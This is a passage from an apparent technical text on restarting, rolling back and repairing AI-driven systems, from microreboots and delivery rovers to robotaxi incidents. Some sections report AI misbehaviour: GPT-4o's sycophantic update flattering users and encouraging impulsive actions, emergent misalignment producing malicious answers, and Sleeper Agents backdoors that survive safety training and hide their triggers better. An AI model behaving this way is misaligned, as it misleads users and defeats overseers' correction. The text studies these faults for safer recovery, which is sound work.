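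MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR),

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recover. A server that fails every 1,000 hours and needs an hour to recover works 99.9 per cent of the time. Cutting the recovery to six minutes raises this to 99.99 per cent, exactly as much as making failures ten times rarer, and it is often easier.

Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004), in *Microreboot*, applied the idea to an online auction site with 500 simulated users. A *microreboot* restarts one small part of a program, such as the part that registers new users, while the rest keeps running. This is safe only if each part keeps everything that must survive, such as bids and account details, in a separate store. They measured how long each kind of restart took under load:

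| What restarts | Average recovery time |
|---|---|
| One part of the application | 0.41 to 0.60 seconds |
| Five linked parts that must restart together | 0.83 seconds |
| The whole application | 7.7 seconds |
| The server process that runs it | 19.1 seconds |

The hardware is more than twenty years old, so the ratios matter more than the absolute times. The researchers also injected three faults, ten minutes apart, and counted the requests that failed. An average of 3,917 requests failed per fault with restarts of the whole process, compared with 78 with microreboots.

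A recovery program first restarted the smallest part that might be at fault. If the errors continued, it restarted larger parts, up to the operating system, and finally alerted a human administrator. It also alerted the administrator when the same failure kept recurring, to avoid endless restarts. A rover needs the same rule, because a restart that seems to work may only postpone the next approach to the bollard.

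About fifty microreboots lose as many requests as one restart of the process. Candea and colleagues conclude that a site can microreboot a part at the slightest suspicion of a fault and lose no more requests than it would by restarting the process, even when up to 98 per cent of the alarms are false. The rover's monitor in the earlier example has a false-alarm rate close to that, but the conclusion does not apply to steering. The monitor gives a false alarm every two seconds, so half-second restarts would leave the rover without its network for about a quarter of the journey.

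Restarting works without a diagnosis because it throws away corrupted temporary data, whatever corrupted it. *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems* sets conditions under which a reboot loses no data, but meeting them does not guarantee that the reboot will fix the problem. A restart also does not clean data kept in separate stores. If a robot saves a street map containing a phantom obstacle to disk, it will reload the obstacle after every restart. Candea and colleagues therefore distinguish *resuscitation*, in which the site serves its users again, from recovery, in which its database is also correct.

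Operators can also restart software before anything fails, a practice that Huang and colleagues named *software rejuvenation* in 1995. Long-running programs often leak memory, reserving it and never releasing it, until the machine runs out. Candea and colleagues reported that some of the largest American financial companies were restarting their servers every day for this reason. In a 30-minute test with two deliberately leaky parts, preventive restarts of the whole process caused 11,915 requests to fail, while restarting parts one after another until enough memory was free caused 1,383 to fail.

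Rejuvenation mainly protects the software around a network, because the network's weights do not wear out with use. The exception is a network that keeps learning in service, since its weights can drift. Restoring its last tested weights on a schedule would serve the same purpose as a daily restart.

### Restarting the controller of a moving machine

An auction site can be offline for 19 seconds without hurting anyone, but a machine keeps moving while its computer restarts. The restart can be safe if it finishes while the fallback controller can still rescue the machine. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) gives the example of one vehicle following another, where the gap keeps closing during the restart and a safety controller then opens it again.

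Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, worked out when such a restart is safe. To protect machines from hackers, they restart the control computer regularly and reload its software from read-only memory. After each restart, the computer stays cut off from all networks while a fallback controller runs and a program calculates when the next restart should happen. A separate timer chip forces the restart at that time and accepts only one setting per cycle, so an intruder cannot postpone it.

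Let *δ* be the time until the next restart begins, *T*ᵣ the time the restart takes, and *T*ₐ a further period under the fallback controller. The restart is safe if three conditions hold:

1. Whatever commands reach the motors, the machine breaks no safety limit before the restart is complete, at *δ* + *T*ᵣ.
2. From any state the machine could be in by then, the fallback controller keeps it within its safety limits for the period *T*ₐ.
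3. By the end of that period, the fallback controller has brought the machine into the recoverable region that the engineers calculated.

The calculated region is a cautious estimate, so the second and third conditions let the restart end slightly outside it, as long as the fallback controller can bring the machine back in. If the machine is so close to a limit that no value of *δ* works, the fallback controller keeps control and steers the machine away from the limit until some value works.

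Abdi and colleagues tested the design on a laboratory helicopter with three degrees of freedom and on a simulated heating system for a warehouse. Both stayed within their safety limits under several simulated attacks. The method adds little overhead to slow systems such as heating and more to unstable ones such as aircraft, because a fast machine leaves less time for each restart.

The free space the small rover needs grows quickly with delay. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, it could travel 1.6 m towards an obstacle during a two-second computer restart. With braking distance and clearance, it needs about 2 m of free space, even if the restart begins at once. Ten seconds of normal driving before each restart would add another 8 m, and few pavements have that much clear space. By contrast, a warehouse that cools by half a degree a minute and can safely lose five degrees can wait ten minutes. The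 rover's designers could reduce the distance with brakes that engage automatically when the computer stops sending signals.

An attacker with full control of the motors can do more harm than a malfunctioning network, so these conditions cover a malfunctioning network too. They also assume that the stored software, including the network's weights, is sound and that the sensor readings are correct.

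A related design, described in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018), restarts the computer only when something has gone wrong. A timer called a *watchdog* triggers the restart when essential programs stop sending it signals. The fallback controller needs to update the motors only once after each restart to keep the machine safe. Engineers have to verify the fallback controller, the decision module and one small auxiliary task, but not the main controller or the operating system. The watchdog gives no protection if a fault changes what the fallback controller computes, because it doesn't detect wrong commands that are sent on time.

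Some machines cannot go without control even briefly while a computer restarts. *FIRED* (2017), which proposes frequent resets as a defence against attacks, gives the example of an aircraft taking off or landing. Such aircraft carry several redundant control computers, which can restart in turn. For delivery drones, the paper treats the cost of spare computers as a concern and a brief loss of control as perhaps acceptable because nobody is on board, but this reasoning leaves out the risk to people on the ground.

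### Rolling back to an earlier version

A rollback is the cheapest remedy that changes the weights. It needs no diagnosis either, only an earlier version that worked and a reason to think that the trouble came with the new one. But a network's behaviour depends on much more than its weights, and a rollback that restores only the weights can create a combination nobody has ever tested. Several other things have to go back with them:

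- **Preprocessing.** Suppose the new version expects brightness values from 0 to 1 and the old one expects 0 to 255. With the new preprocessing, the old network receives images that are almost black, and it still returns steering commands.
- **Thresholds.** Engineers set the monitor's alarm level for the confidence scores of one particular network. If the old network's scores run lower, the monitor will stop the rover constantly. If they run higher, it will miss errors.
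- **Prompts.** A language model receives standing instructions with every conversation, and engineers adjust these to the quirks of the current version.
- **Data.** The old software may be unable to read maps that the new version has saved. Engineers also need a record of the data on which they trained and tested the old version, or they cannot tell what it is known to do well.

Even a complete rollback can perform poorly if conditions have changed since the old network was last used. The company may have fitted a new camera lens, or the city may have repainted its bollards. A rollback also brings back any flaw that the newer version had fixed. Engineers should therefore run the old version through the current tests, including those they wrote after they retired it.

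### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback from users. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

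The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear to staff, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Using both remedies made sense because changing the instructions worked quickly but fixed only part of the problem.

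Circumstances favoured a rollback because the previous version had been in service only days before, so users' questions had hardly changed, and ChatGPT could keep running throughout. OpenAI describes the restored version as more balanced, though neither account gives a measurement. The rollback did not repair the training process that had produced the fault, so the company announced changes to its training, feedback and tests.

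### Testing a corrected component and returning it in stages

After a repair, engineers have to find out whether the fault has gone and whether anything else has broken. For the rover's retrained network, a cautious company might proceed as follows:

1. *Regression tests* check that the network still handles everything the old one handled, such as kerbs, prams and wet leaves.
2. A replay feeds the network the recorded images from the incident, together with variants in which the shadow is longer or the bollard is another colour.
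3. The network runs in shadow mode on live images, and engineers examine the moments when its commands differ from those of the version in control.
4. Ten of the company's 1,000 rovers use the new network on real deliveries.
5. The rest of the fleet follows, with the previous version ready for another rollback.

Replay has two weaknesses. If engineers retrained the network on the incident images, it may pass only because it has memorised them, so they need to keep some variants out of training. The recorded images also stop matching what the camera would have captured once the new network steers differently from the old one, so a longer test needs a simulator or a real pavement in low sun.

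Trying a repair on a small share of the fleet limits the harm if the repair is bad, but it reveals rare faults slowly. Suppose the steering error occurs at random, on average once in 2,000 hours of driving. Ten rovers working eight hours a day need 25 days to drive that long, and even an unrepaired network would have a 37 per cent chance of finishing those 25 days without an error. The company learns more by sending those ten rovers west on sunny afternoons.

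Releasing in stages also catches only the problems that someone measures. Before fully releasing its update, OpenAI tested it offline, asked experts to try it and gave it to a small number of users. The offline results were generally good and the users liked it. Some experts thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. User approval was a poor check because the model's training had probably rewarded that approval too much. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics are good.

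### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for settling many of these decisions in advance. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes future changes and their tests, and FDA reviews them with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact.

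In the previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria before retraining the model and keeps the test data away from the model's developers. If the new version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the change.

In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms. The retrained version must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and the share of real emergencies it detects may not fall more than a fixed margin below the original device's.

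The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. Suppose the original detects 90 per cent of emergencies, the margin is 2 percentage points, and each update lowers detection by 1.5 points. Every update would pass if the manufacturer compared it only with its predecessor, and after five updates the software would detect 82.5 per cent. The second update would fail if it were compared with the original, because the total loss would be 3 points. FDA recommends testing against both the original and the previous version. It also asks manufacturers to assess how the planned changes affect one another and what their combined effect is, which was the problem with OpenAI's update.

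These plans are of limited help in recovering from an unexpected fault because they cover specific changes that the manufacturer foresaw. A significant repair outside the plan will probably need a new application, and the device may have to stay out of use or run an older version in the meantime. FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria or a plan for rolling back an update. Having a rollback plan makes a manufacturer much better prepared for an unexpected fault.

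Other regulators may follow. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised principles for such plans. FDA (2026) has asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

### When repair does harm

Critics of mandatory repair point out that a repair is a change, and any change can cause faults. OpenAI intended its faulty update as an improvement. Phan and colleagues retrained a simulated rover while its fallback controller drove, and after 20,000 updates the rover earned less reward than before. A neural network is especially prone to this because many of the same weights affect its response to shadows, kerbs and children, so training that corrects one response can shift the others. Regression tests detect such damage only in the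 situations they include.

This argument is strong against hasty retraining but weaker against restarts and rollbacks, which return the system to a state that people have already tested. It also supports keeping each repair small, because if engineers change the training data, the camera settings and the monitor's threshold all at once, they will not know which change helped or which to undo.

Repair also takes machines out of service. If the company parked 1,000 rovers for six weeks of retraining, at eight hours a day, it would lose 336,000 hours of deliveries. If it knew that the error occurs only in the last hour of sunlight on west-facing pavements, which make up a tenth of the pavements it uses, it could close those pavements for that hour and lose about 4,200 hours over the same six weeks. A company that does not know when and where the error occurs cannot make this saving, but it can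 return to an earlier version, if that version did better, or withdraw the network and deliver with human drivers.

Even an easy restart erases temporary data that might have explained the failure, including the program's list of objects in front of the rover. Operators of large internet services accept this because they would rather restore service first and look for the cause later. A rover parked in a safe place has time to copy its memory and the last minute of images to disk before it restarts. Without that copy, engineers may see the rover drive past the bollard the next morning and have no way to tell whether the restart fixed the problem or the sun had moved.

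## Whether the fault is still there after a restart

Automatic return and quick restarts make sense only if the failure is unlikely to recur immediately. If a delivery rover's network misreads every hard shadow, the rover will need its fallback controller at each bollard on a sunny street, and the monitor has to catch the error each time. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of such errors, independently of one another, has about an even chance of missing at least one of fourteen. But if a leaf blew across the lens, the fault is gone before anyone can inspect it, and waiting for a person only delays the parcel.

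### Gray's two kinds of software fault

Much of the confidence in restarts goes back to Jim Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), which analysed failures of fault-tolerant computers made by Tandem. Gray called a fault that repeats on every retry a *Bohrbug*, after Bohr's solid model of the atom. He called a fault that vanishes on retry, often when a programmer looks for it, a *Heisenbug*, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

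Gray read the error logs of the spooler, a program that queues print jobs, on several dozen systems to find out how common each kind was. The spooler ran as pairs of processes. When one process detected a fault, it stopped and its partner retried the operation. Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug if the partner failed too, which happened in only 1 of 132 faults. Gray also cites a study of an IBM operating system that had recovery routines for about 90 per cent of software faults. The routines kept the system running in 76 per cent of the cases they handled, or about two thirds of all the software faults.

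The spooler figure comes from one mature program and may not hold elsewhere. Gray explained that reviews, tests and months of use had already removed most of the faults that always repeat. The remaining faults occurred only through a rare coincidence, such as full storage, a lost signal or two processes reaching the same data in the wrong order, and conditions were usually slightly different on a retry. By contrast, about a third of the 166 failures that Tandem's customers reported over seven months were recurring problems in new hardware or software.

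### Why a network usually repeats its errors

Many of a network's repeatable errors remain in service even after testing. Engineers who find an image that the network always misreads have no line of code to correct, as a programmer would for a fault that always recurs in ordinary software.

A restart reloads the same weights, so a network with fixed weights performs the same arithmetic on the same image and repeats any error. A second copy fails in the same way, as Gray observed of two processors that run the same program in lockstep.

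Sampling is one exception. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer after a bad one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on ordinary conversations mixed with code that had deliberate security holes. They then asked it eight questions 100 times each, telling it to format its answers as program text. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code, 22.3 per cent of the answers were harmful. A user who tried again would have got an acceptable answer about three times in four on average, from the same weights.

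Timing also matters because the rover's next image comes a tenth of a second later and from a slightly different position. The error may not recur if it depended on exactly where the shadow's edge fell, but it will if any hard shadow causes it. Some chips also add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding and can change a close decision.

The last exception is accumulated state, such as a driving program's list of nearby objects or a chatbot's conversation so far. An error that depended on this state cannot return after a restart until similar state has built up again. A rover that works well for a minute after a restart may still fail after an hour.

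### Five places where a fault can lie

| Where the fault lies | Example | After a restart | Matching remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passing input | A leaf covers the lens for half a second | Gone, and it would have gone anyway | Discard the affected images |
| Running memory or context | The program keeps predicting the path of a "pedestrian" that was really a shadow | Gone, unless the program reloads it from disk | Clear the memory |
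| The weights | The network takes hard shadows for kerbs | Still there | Roll back or retrain |
| A lasting change in the environment | The city repaints its bollards in a colour that the training images lacked | Still there, and older versions have it too | Avoid those streets, then retrain on new images |
| A wrong specification | Training rewarded speed and ignored cycle lanes, so the rover cuts across them | Still there, and it returns after every retraining with the same reward | Correct the reward, then retrain |

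A single failure can involve more than one of these. The low sun was temporary, and the network's weights turned it into a steering error. Waiting an hour would solve the problem for that day, and successful retraining would solve it for later days too. Before returning control, the team needs to know which contributing conditions will still hold.

When the specification is wrong, successful training produces weights that behave badly, so the fault is easy to mistake for bad weights. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose at OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained a language model, o3-mini, with an automatic grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in one subject, such as car maintenance. Most of the resulting models eventually earned the maximum reward, and many also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Repeating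 the training with the same grader would probably reproduce the fault. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had a milder version of this problem, since users' thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery.

### Training runs restarted before a loss spike

Engineers who train large language models have tested restarts at large scale. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights in hundreds of thousands of small steps and records the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Occasionally the loss jumps, an event called a *loss spike*. Engineers recover by restarting from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's state. The optimizer is the part of the program that adjusts the weights, and its state consists of running averages that affect the size of the next adjustments.

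The classic case from 2022 is Google's training of PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the loss spiked roughly 20 times, and that the engineers recovered by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipping the data that had triggered it. When the PaLM team trained on the same data from a different, earlier checkpoint, the loss did not spike, so the failure needed a particular combination of data and internal state.

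*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the training of a 300-billion-weight model, attributes spikes to the same kind of interaction. When its training program detects a spike, it skips the update and later mixes the data back in at random. If the spike persists, the program makes smaller adjustments to the weights. But sometimes the input itself is at fault. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to abnormally repetitive text, such as a single word fragment filling the model's entire input.

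A fault in saved state can persist through repeated restarts, as a recent training run shows. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of a 375-billion-weight model at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The training program saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and a monitor restarted the run after a serious spike. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 ten times. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps.

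The team went back further, to step 196,000. The run then passed the trouble spot, as did four later attempts that resumed at step 199,500 on the new path. The checkpoint used before had evidently already contained the fault, even though the loss still looked normal when the program saved it. Spikes returned a few hundred steps later, however, and the run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500, about 20 steps before the next spike. The run got past this stretch after a rollback to step 200,000.

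The team deliberately gave the monitor no limit on repeated restarts, because an engineer can infer from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint is suspect. In training, the only loss is computing time, but a rover that repeated an error forty times would be a danger to pedestrians.

Restarting from an even earlier point may also fail to remove the fault. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, provoked spikes in much smaller models by training them with unusually large adjustments. Skipping the triggering data and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike. A small change to the network's design, letting it learn scaling factors in the normalization layers that keep internal signals at a steady size, made sudden spikes much rarer in all five matched pairs of runs.

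Chen and colleagues also studied a slower failure, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates beyond recovery. Rounding errors in the model's final layer grew by orders of magnitude before each collapse. Computing that layer at higher precision kept the runs stable for as long as the researchers continued them. Restarting from a healthy-looking checkpoint without changing the precision would probably only have delayed the collapse.

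Researchers still do not know why the loss spikes in the largest training runs, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the cause among its open problems. Teams have learned to work around spikes by trial and error, changing the data, the checkpoint or the step size. A rover's weights stay fixed while it drives, so there is less to change when it restarts, but its saved files can carry a fault across a restart, as a checkpoint can.

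### Reversing a fault in the weights

Correcting weights can be surprisingly quick. Wang and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised data set, in this case 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. They measured this effect with 44 questions and an automatic grader.

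They then trained the damaged model on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, the share of malicious answers had fallen to 0.1 per cent, representing a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, reducing the share to 0.5 per cent. However, it removed the broad misbehaviour more thoroughly than the insecure coding, and the resulting model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. In a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level even after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to this one type of fault.

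Follow-up studies in 2026 disagree about how general the effect is. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that most kinds of good data suppressed the misbehaviour in three open models, whatever bad data had caused it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that misbehaviour dropped steeply regardless of how long the bad training had lasted. It also found that models trained to be safe quickly lost their safety when trained on unsafe answers. If a model changes that easily, the next update may undo the repair.

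Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to doubt the speed of recovery: most of the rapid recovery they saw disappeared when they made the training answers similar in length. They alternately trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky and sound financial advice. When the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, 40 sound examples seemed to correct the model, and it resisted a second round of training on risky advice. With similar lengths, the risky training took effect again.

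*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that damage and repair were not reversible in Meta's Llama 3.1. One set of corrective data reduced the model's score for unsafe answers from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, but over further rounds of bad and good training the score settled at about 0.77. These studies used different models, data and tests, so they do not show which result is typical. A team with a damaged model would have to test the correction, including on questions like those in the original bad data.

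Dubiński and colleagues show why that last check matters. They repeated the sequence of training on insecure code and then on good data, this time with up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The corrected GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to the standard questions. When they asked for answers formatted as program text, as in the bad training data, harmful answers were about ten times as frequent. That rate was only 0.41 per cent, so the correction had removed most of the fault, but a test without the formatting instruction would have made the removal look almost complete.

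### Hidden behaviour that survives correction

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared, then gave them standard safety training. *Sleeper Agents* reports that the hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Training that provoked the bad behaviour in order to penalise it could teach a model to recognise its cue more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

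*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Training changes weights in response to errors, and training that never includes the cue doesn't produce the errors that the cue triggers. Similarly, if a rover's makers retrained it only on images from cloudy days, it would steer correctly throughout, and the training would do little to change how it responds to low sun.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication with two Llama models, found that whether further training removed the hidden behaviour depended on the model and on how the researchers had inserted it. In some cases the behaviour disappeared early in the corrective training and came back as that training continued. In others it stayed away until the researchers trained the model for something else. The 2024 result therefore does not mean that such faults always survive, but a clean test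 straight after a correction is weak evidence that the fault is gone.

All these researchers knew what they had put into their models and what would trigger it. The rover's makers do not know what besides a hard shadow might trigger the steering error, so they can test only the conditions they think of.

### Finding out where the fault lies

A team can often locate a fault without understanding it, by changing one thing at a time, much as the K2-Horizon engineers changed the checkpoint. If the rover saved its images and memory before restarting, its makers could proceed like this:

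1. Run the recorded images through a fresh copy of the network with empty memory. If the error returns, clearing the memory will not cure it.
2. If it does not return, load the saved memory and try again. An error that appears only now depends on that memory.
3. Look for damaged or blocked images, and test whether the error disappears without them.
4. Give the same images to an earlier version of the network. If that version steers correctly, the newer weights are the main suspect. If both fail, the environment may have changed, or both versions may share a gap in their training data. Older pictures of the same street can help to separate these two explanations.
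5. Calculate the reward that the bad manoeuvre would have earned in training. A high reward points to the specification.

Engineers can also look for the fault inside the network. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, associated with toxic characters in text, that grew noticeably stronger when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad. At that level, the model's answers still showed no misbehaviour in tests. But the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for and could compare the model with its undamaged original.

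Sometimes the error will not reappear in any of these tests, perhaps because it depended on timing or on something the rover did not record. The makers then cannot tell a Heisenbug from a fault in the weights that appears only in unusual light. Fixed weights normally repeat their errors, so it is more cautious to assume that the fault will return in similar conditions. The makers can keep the rover out of those conditions without knowing which part caused the error.

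### What ten clean retries rule out

Suppose an operator sends the rover past the same bollard ten more times and it steers correctly each time. If each approach independently has a chance *p* of an error, the chance of ten clean passes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| Chance of an error per approach | Chance of ten clean passes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 in 4 | 5.6 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | 35 per cent |
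| 1 in 100 | 90 per cent |

Ten clean passes make it very unlikely that the rover fails half the time. But at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, they rule out only error rates above about 26 per cent. The operator would need 299 clean passes to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100, and nearly 3,000 to rule out 1 in 1,000. If the company's rovers make 5,000 such approaches on a sunny afternoon, an error rate of 1 in 100 means about 50 errors.

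The clean retries are also weaker evidence than they might seem. Suppose the makers were 80 per cent sure beforehand that the weights were at fault. Suppose they also expected faulty weights to cause an error on one approach in ten, and expected no recurrence if the weights were sound. After ten clean passes, they should still be 58 per cent sure that the weights were at fault. A single repeat of the error would have been much stronger evidence, because it would have ruled out the harmless explanation.

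Even these figures overstate how informative the test is, because ten passes within a few minutes are not independent. If a cloud covered the sun after the first stop, all ten took place without the hard shadow, so they are almost no evidence that the system will work on the next sunny afternoon.

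## Whether a stopped system is safe

Operators who cannot tell whether a fault will recur often leave the machine switched off, assuming it can do no harm while stationary. That depends on where it stops, since a delivery rover that is safe on a wide pavement would be dangerous on a level crossing. Driverless taxis provide much better evidence than delivery rovers because they have stopped in live traffic many times since 2023, sometimes dozens at a time. In several of these incidents, the cars did what their designers had planned for when something went wrong, and doing so caused harm.

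### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at a junction in central San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. It hit her, stopped, and then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 6 m. Cruise (2024) later released an investigation that it had commissioned from a law firm, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data:

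| Seconds from the taxi's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, at the last moment when braking could still have prevented contact |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer to the right |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops for less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 | It moves off again and reaches about 12 km/h |
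| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

The taxi drove on because its software misjudged where the pedestrian was and selected the wrong response to the collision. After a frontal impact with a person, the taxi should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Just before the collision, the laser scanners detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded an impact on the taxi's side. It therefore selected a milder response, a stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it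 drove on to find a better place to stop.

Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Cruise ranked five degraded states, each with its own response. A car with a trivial defect would finish its shift, a more seriously affected one would pull over at the roadside, and one that had lost its main driving software would stop in its lane. But the ranking depended on what had failed inside the car, and nothing had failed when the taxi moved off. The dragging ended when a crude check detected that the left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others. The taxi could detect this without recognising a person, but it took about four seconds to react.

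Pulling over is usually better than stopping in the lane, and critics of J3016 want manufacturers to aim for more than a stop in the lane. Cruise's accident shows that a car must first detect accurately what is around and underneath it, and a collision is one of the events most likely to cause errors in that detection. The accident is therefore evidence against moving automatically after an impact. It is not evidence that the first stop was dangerous, since the pedestrian would have been better off if the taxi had stayed there.

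California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the second movement. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere. It then recalled the software in 950 vehicles through a federal filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). Cruise had spent about three weeks searching driving records and running simulations, and concluded that the error could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. It reported that the taxi would have remained stationary with the new software. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless ones before they returned to service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

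### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm its decision before it goes. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a burst of these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described some cars that put on their hazard lights and stopped short of a junction, and others that stopped in the middle of one while drivers swerved around them.

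Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and reported that they had worked well in smaller outages. In this larger outage, more cars sent requests at once under the same procedure.

As the blackout continued and officials urged residents to stay off the roads, Waymo suspended its service in the area. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began updating the software to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out.

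The update should reduce waiting, but it also leaves more decisions to the car. Whether that is safe depends on how often the remote workers had been correcting the car. If they almost always approved what it already intended, the requests mainly caused delay. If they corrected one intention in fifty, the software might have to get many difficult decisions right by itself on a day with 7,000 crossings. Waymo did not publish the rate of corrections, the number of cars that waited or the length of their waits.

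In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the incident exposes a gap in J3016. He has spent four years pressing SAE to add a minimum standard to the definition of a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for help, but one that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably only Level 3. Smith also speculated that the power cut might have caused the jams by taking down the wireless network, or that the cars might have rejected the remote workers' suggestions as unsafe. Waymo attributes the jams to the backlog and mentions neither possibility.

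### Waiting cars that run out of charge

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars stalled in the gridlock that followed a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them away, Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. Human drivers were stuck too, one of them for two hours, so the robotaxis may have caused only part of the jam.

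Unlike a parked petrol car with its engine off, a stopped robotaxi keeps using energy because its sensors and computers have to stay on. If these and the air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts and the car has 6 kilowatt-hours left, then after two hours it can no longer pull over, make way for an ambulance or act on a remote worker's advice. A stop that was acceptable for ten minutes has then become an obstruction that only a tow truck can remove, and the tow truck has to get through the same traffic to reach it.

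A designer can deal with this by limiting how long the car may stay stopped, based on its remaining charge. The car would drive to a parking place while it still had enough energy, or request a tow before the road filled up. It is unclear what Waymo changed after the holiday.

### Apollo Go, Wuhan, March 2026

The largest known stop of this kind happened on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, where Baidu runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about cars blocking the road. A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) put the number of cars at 100 or more.

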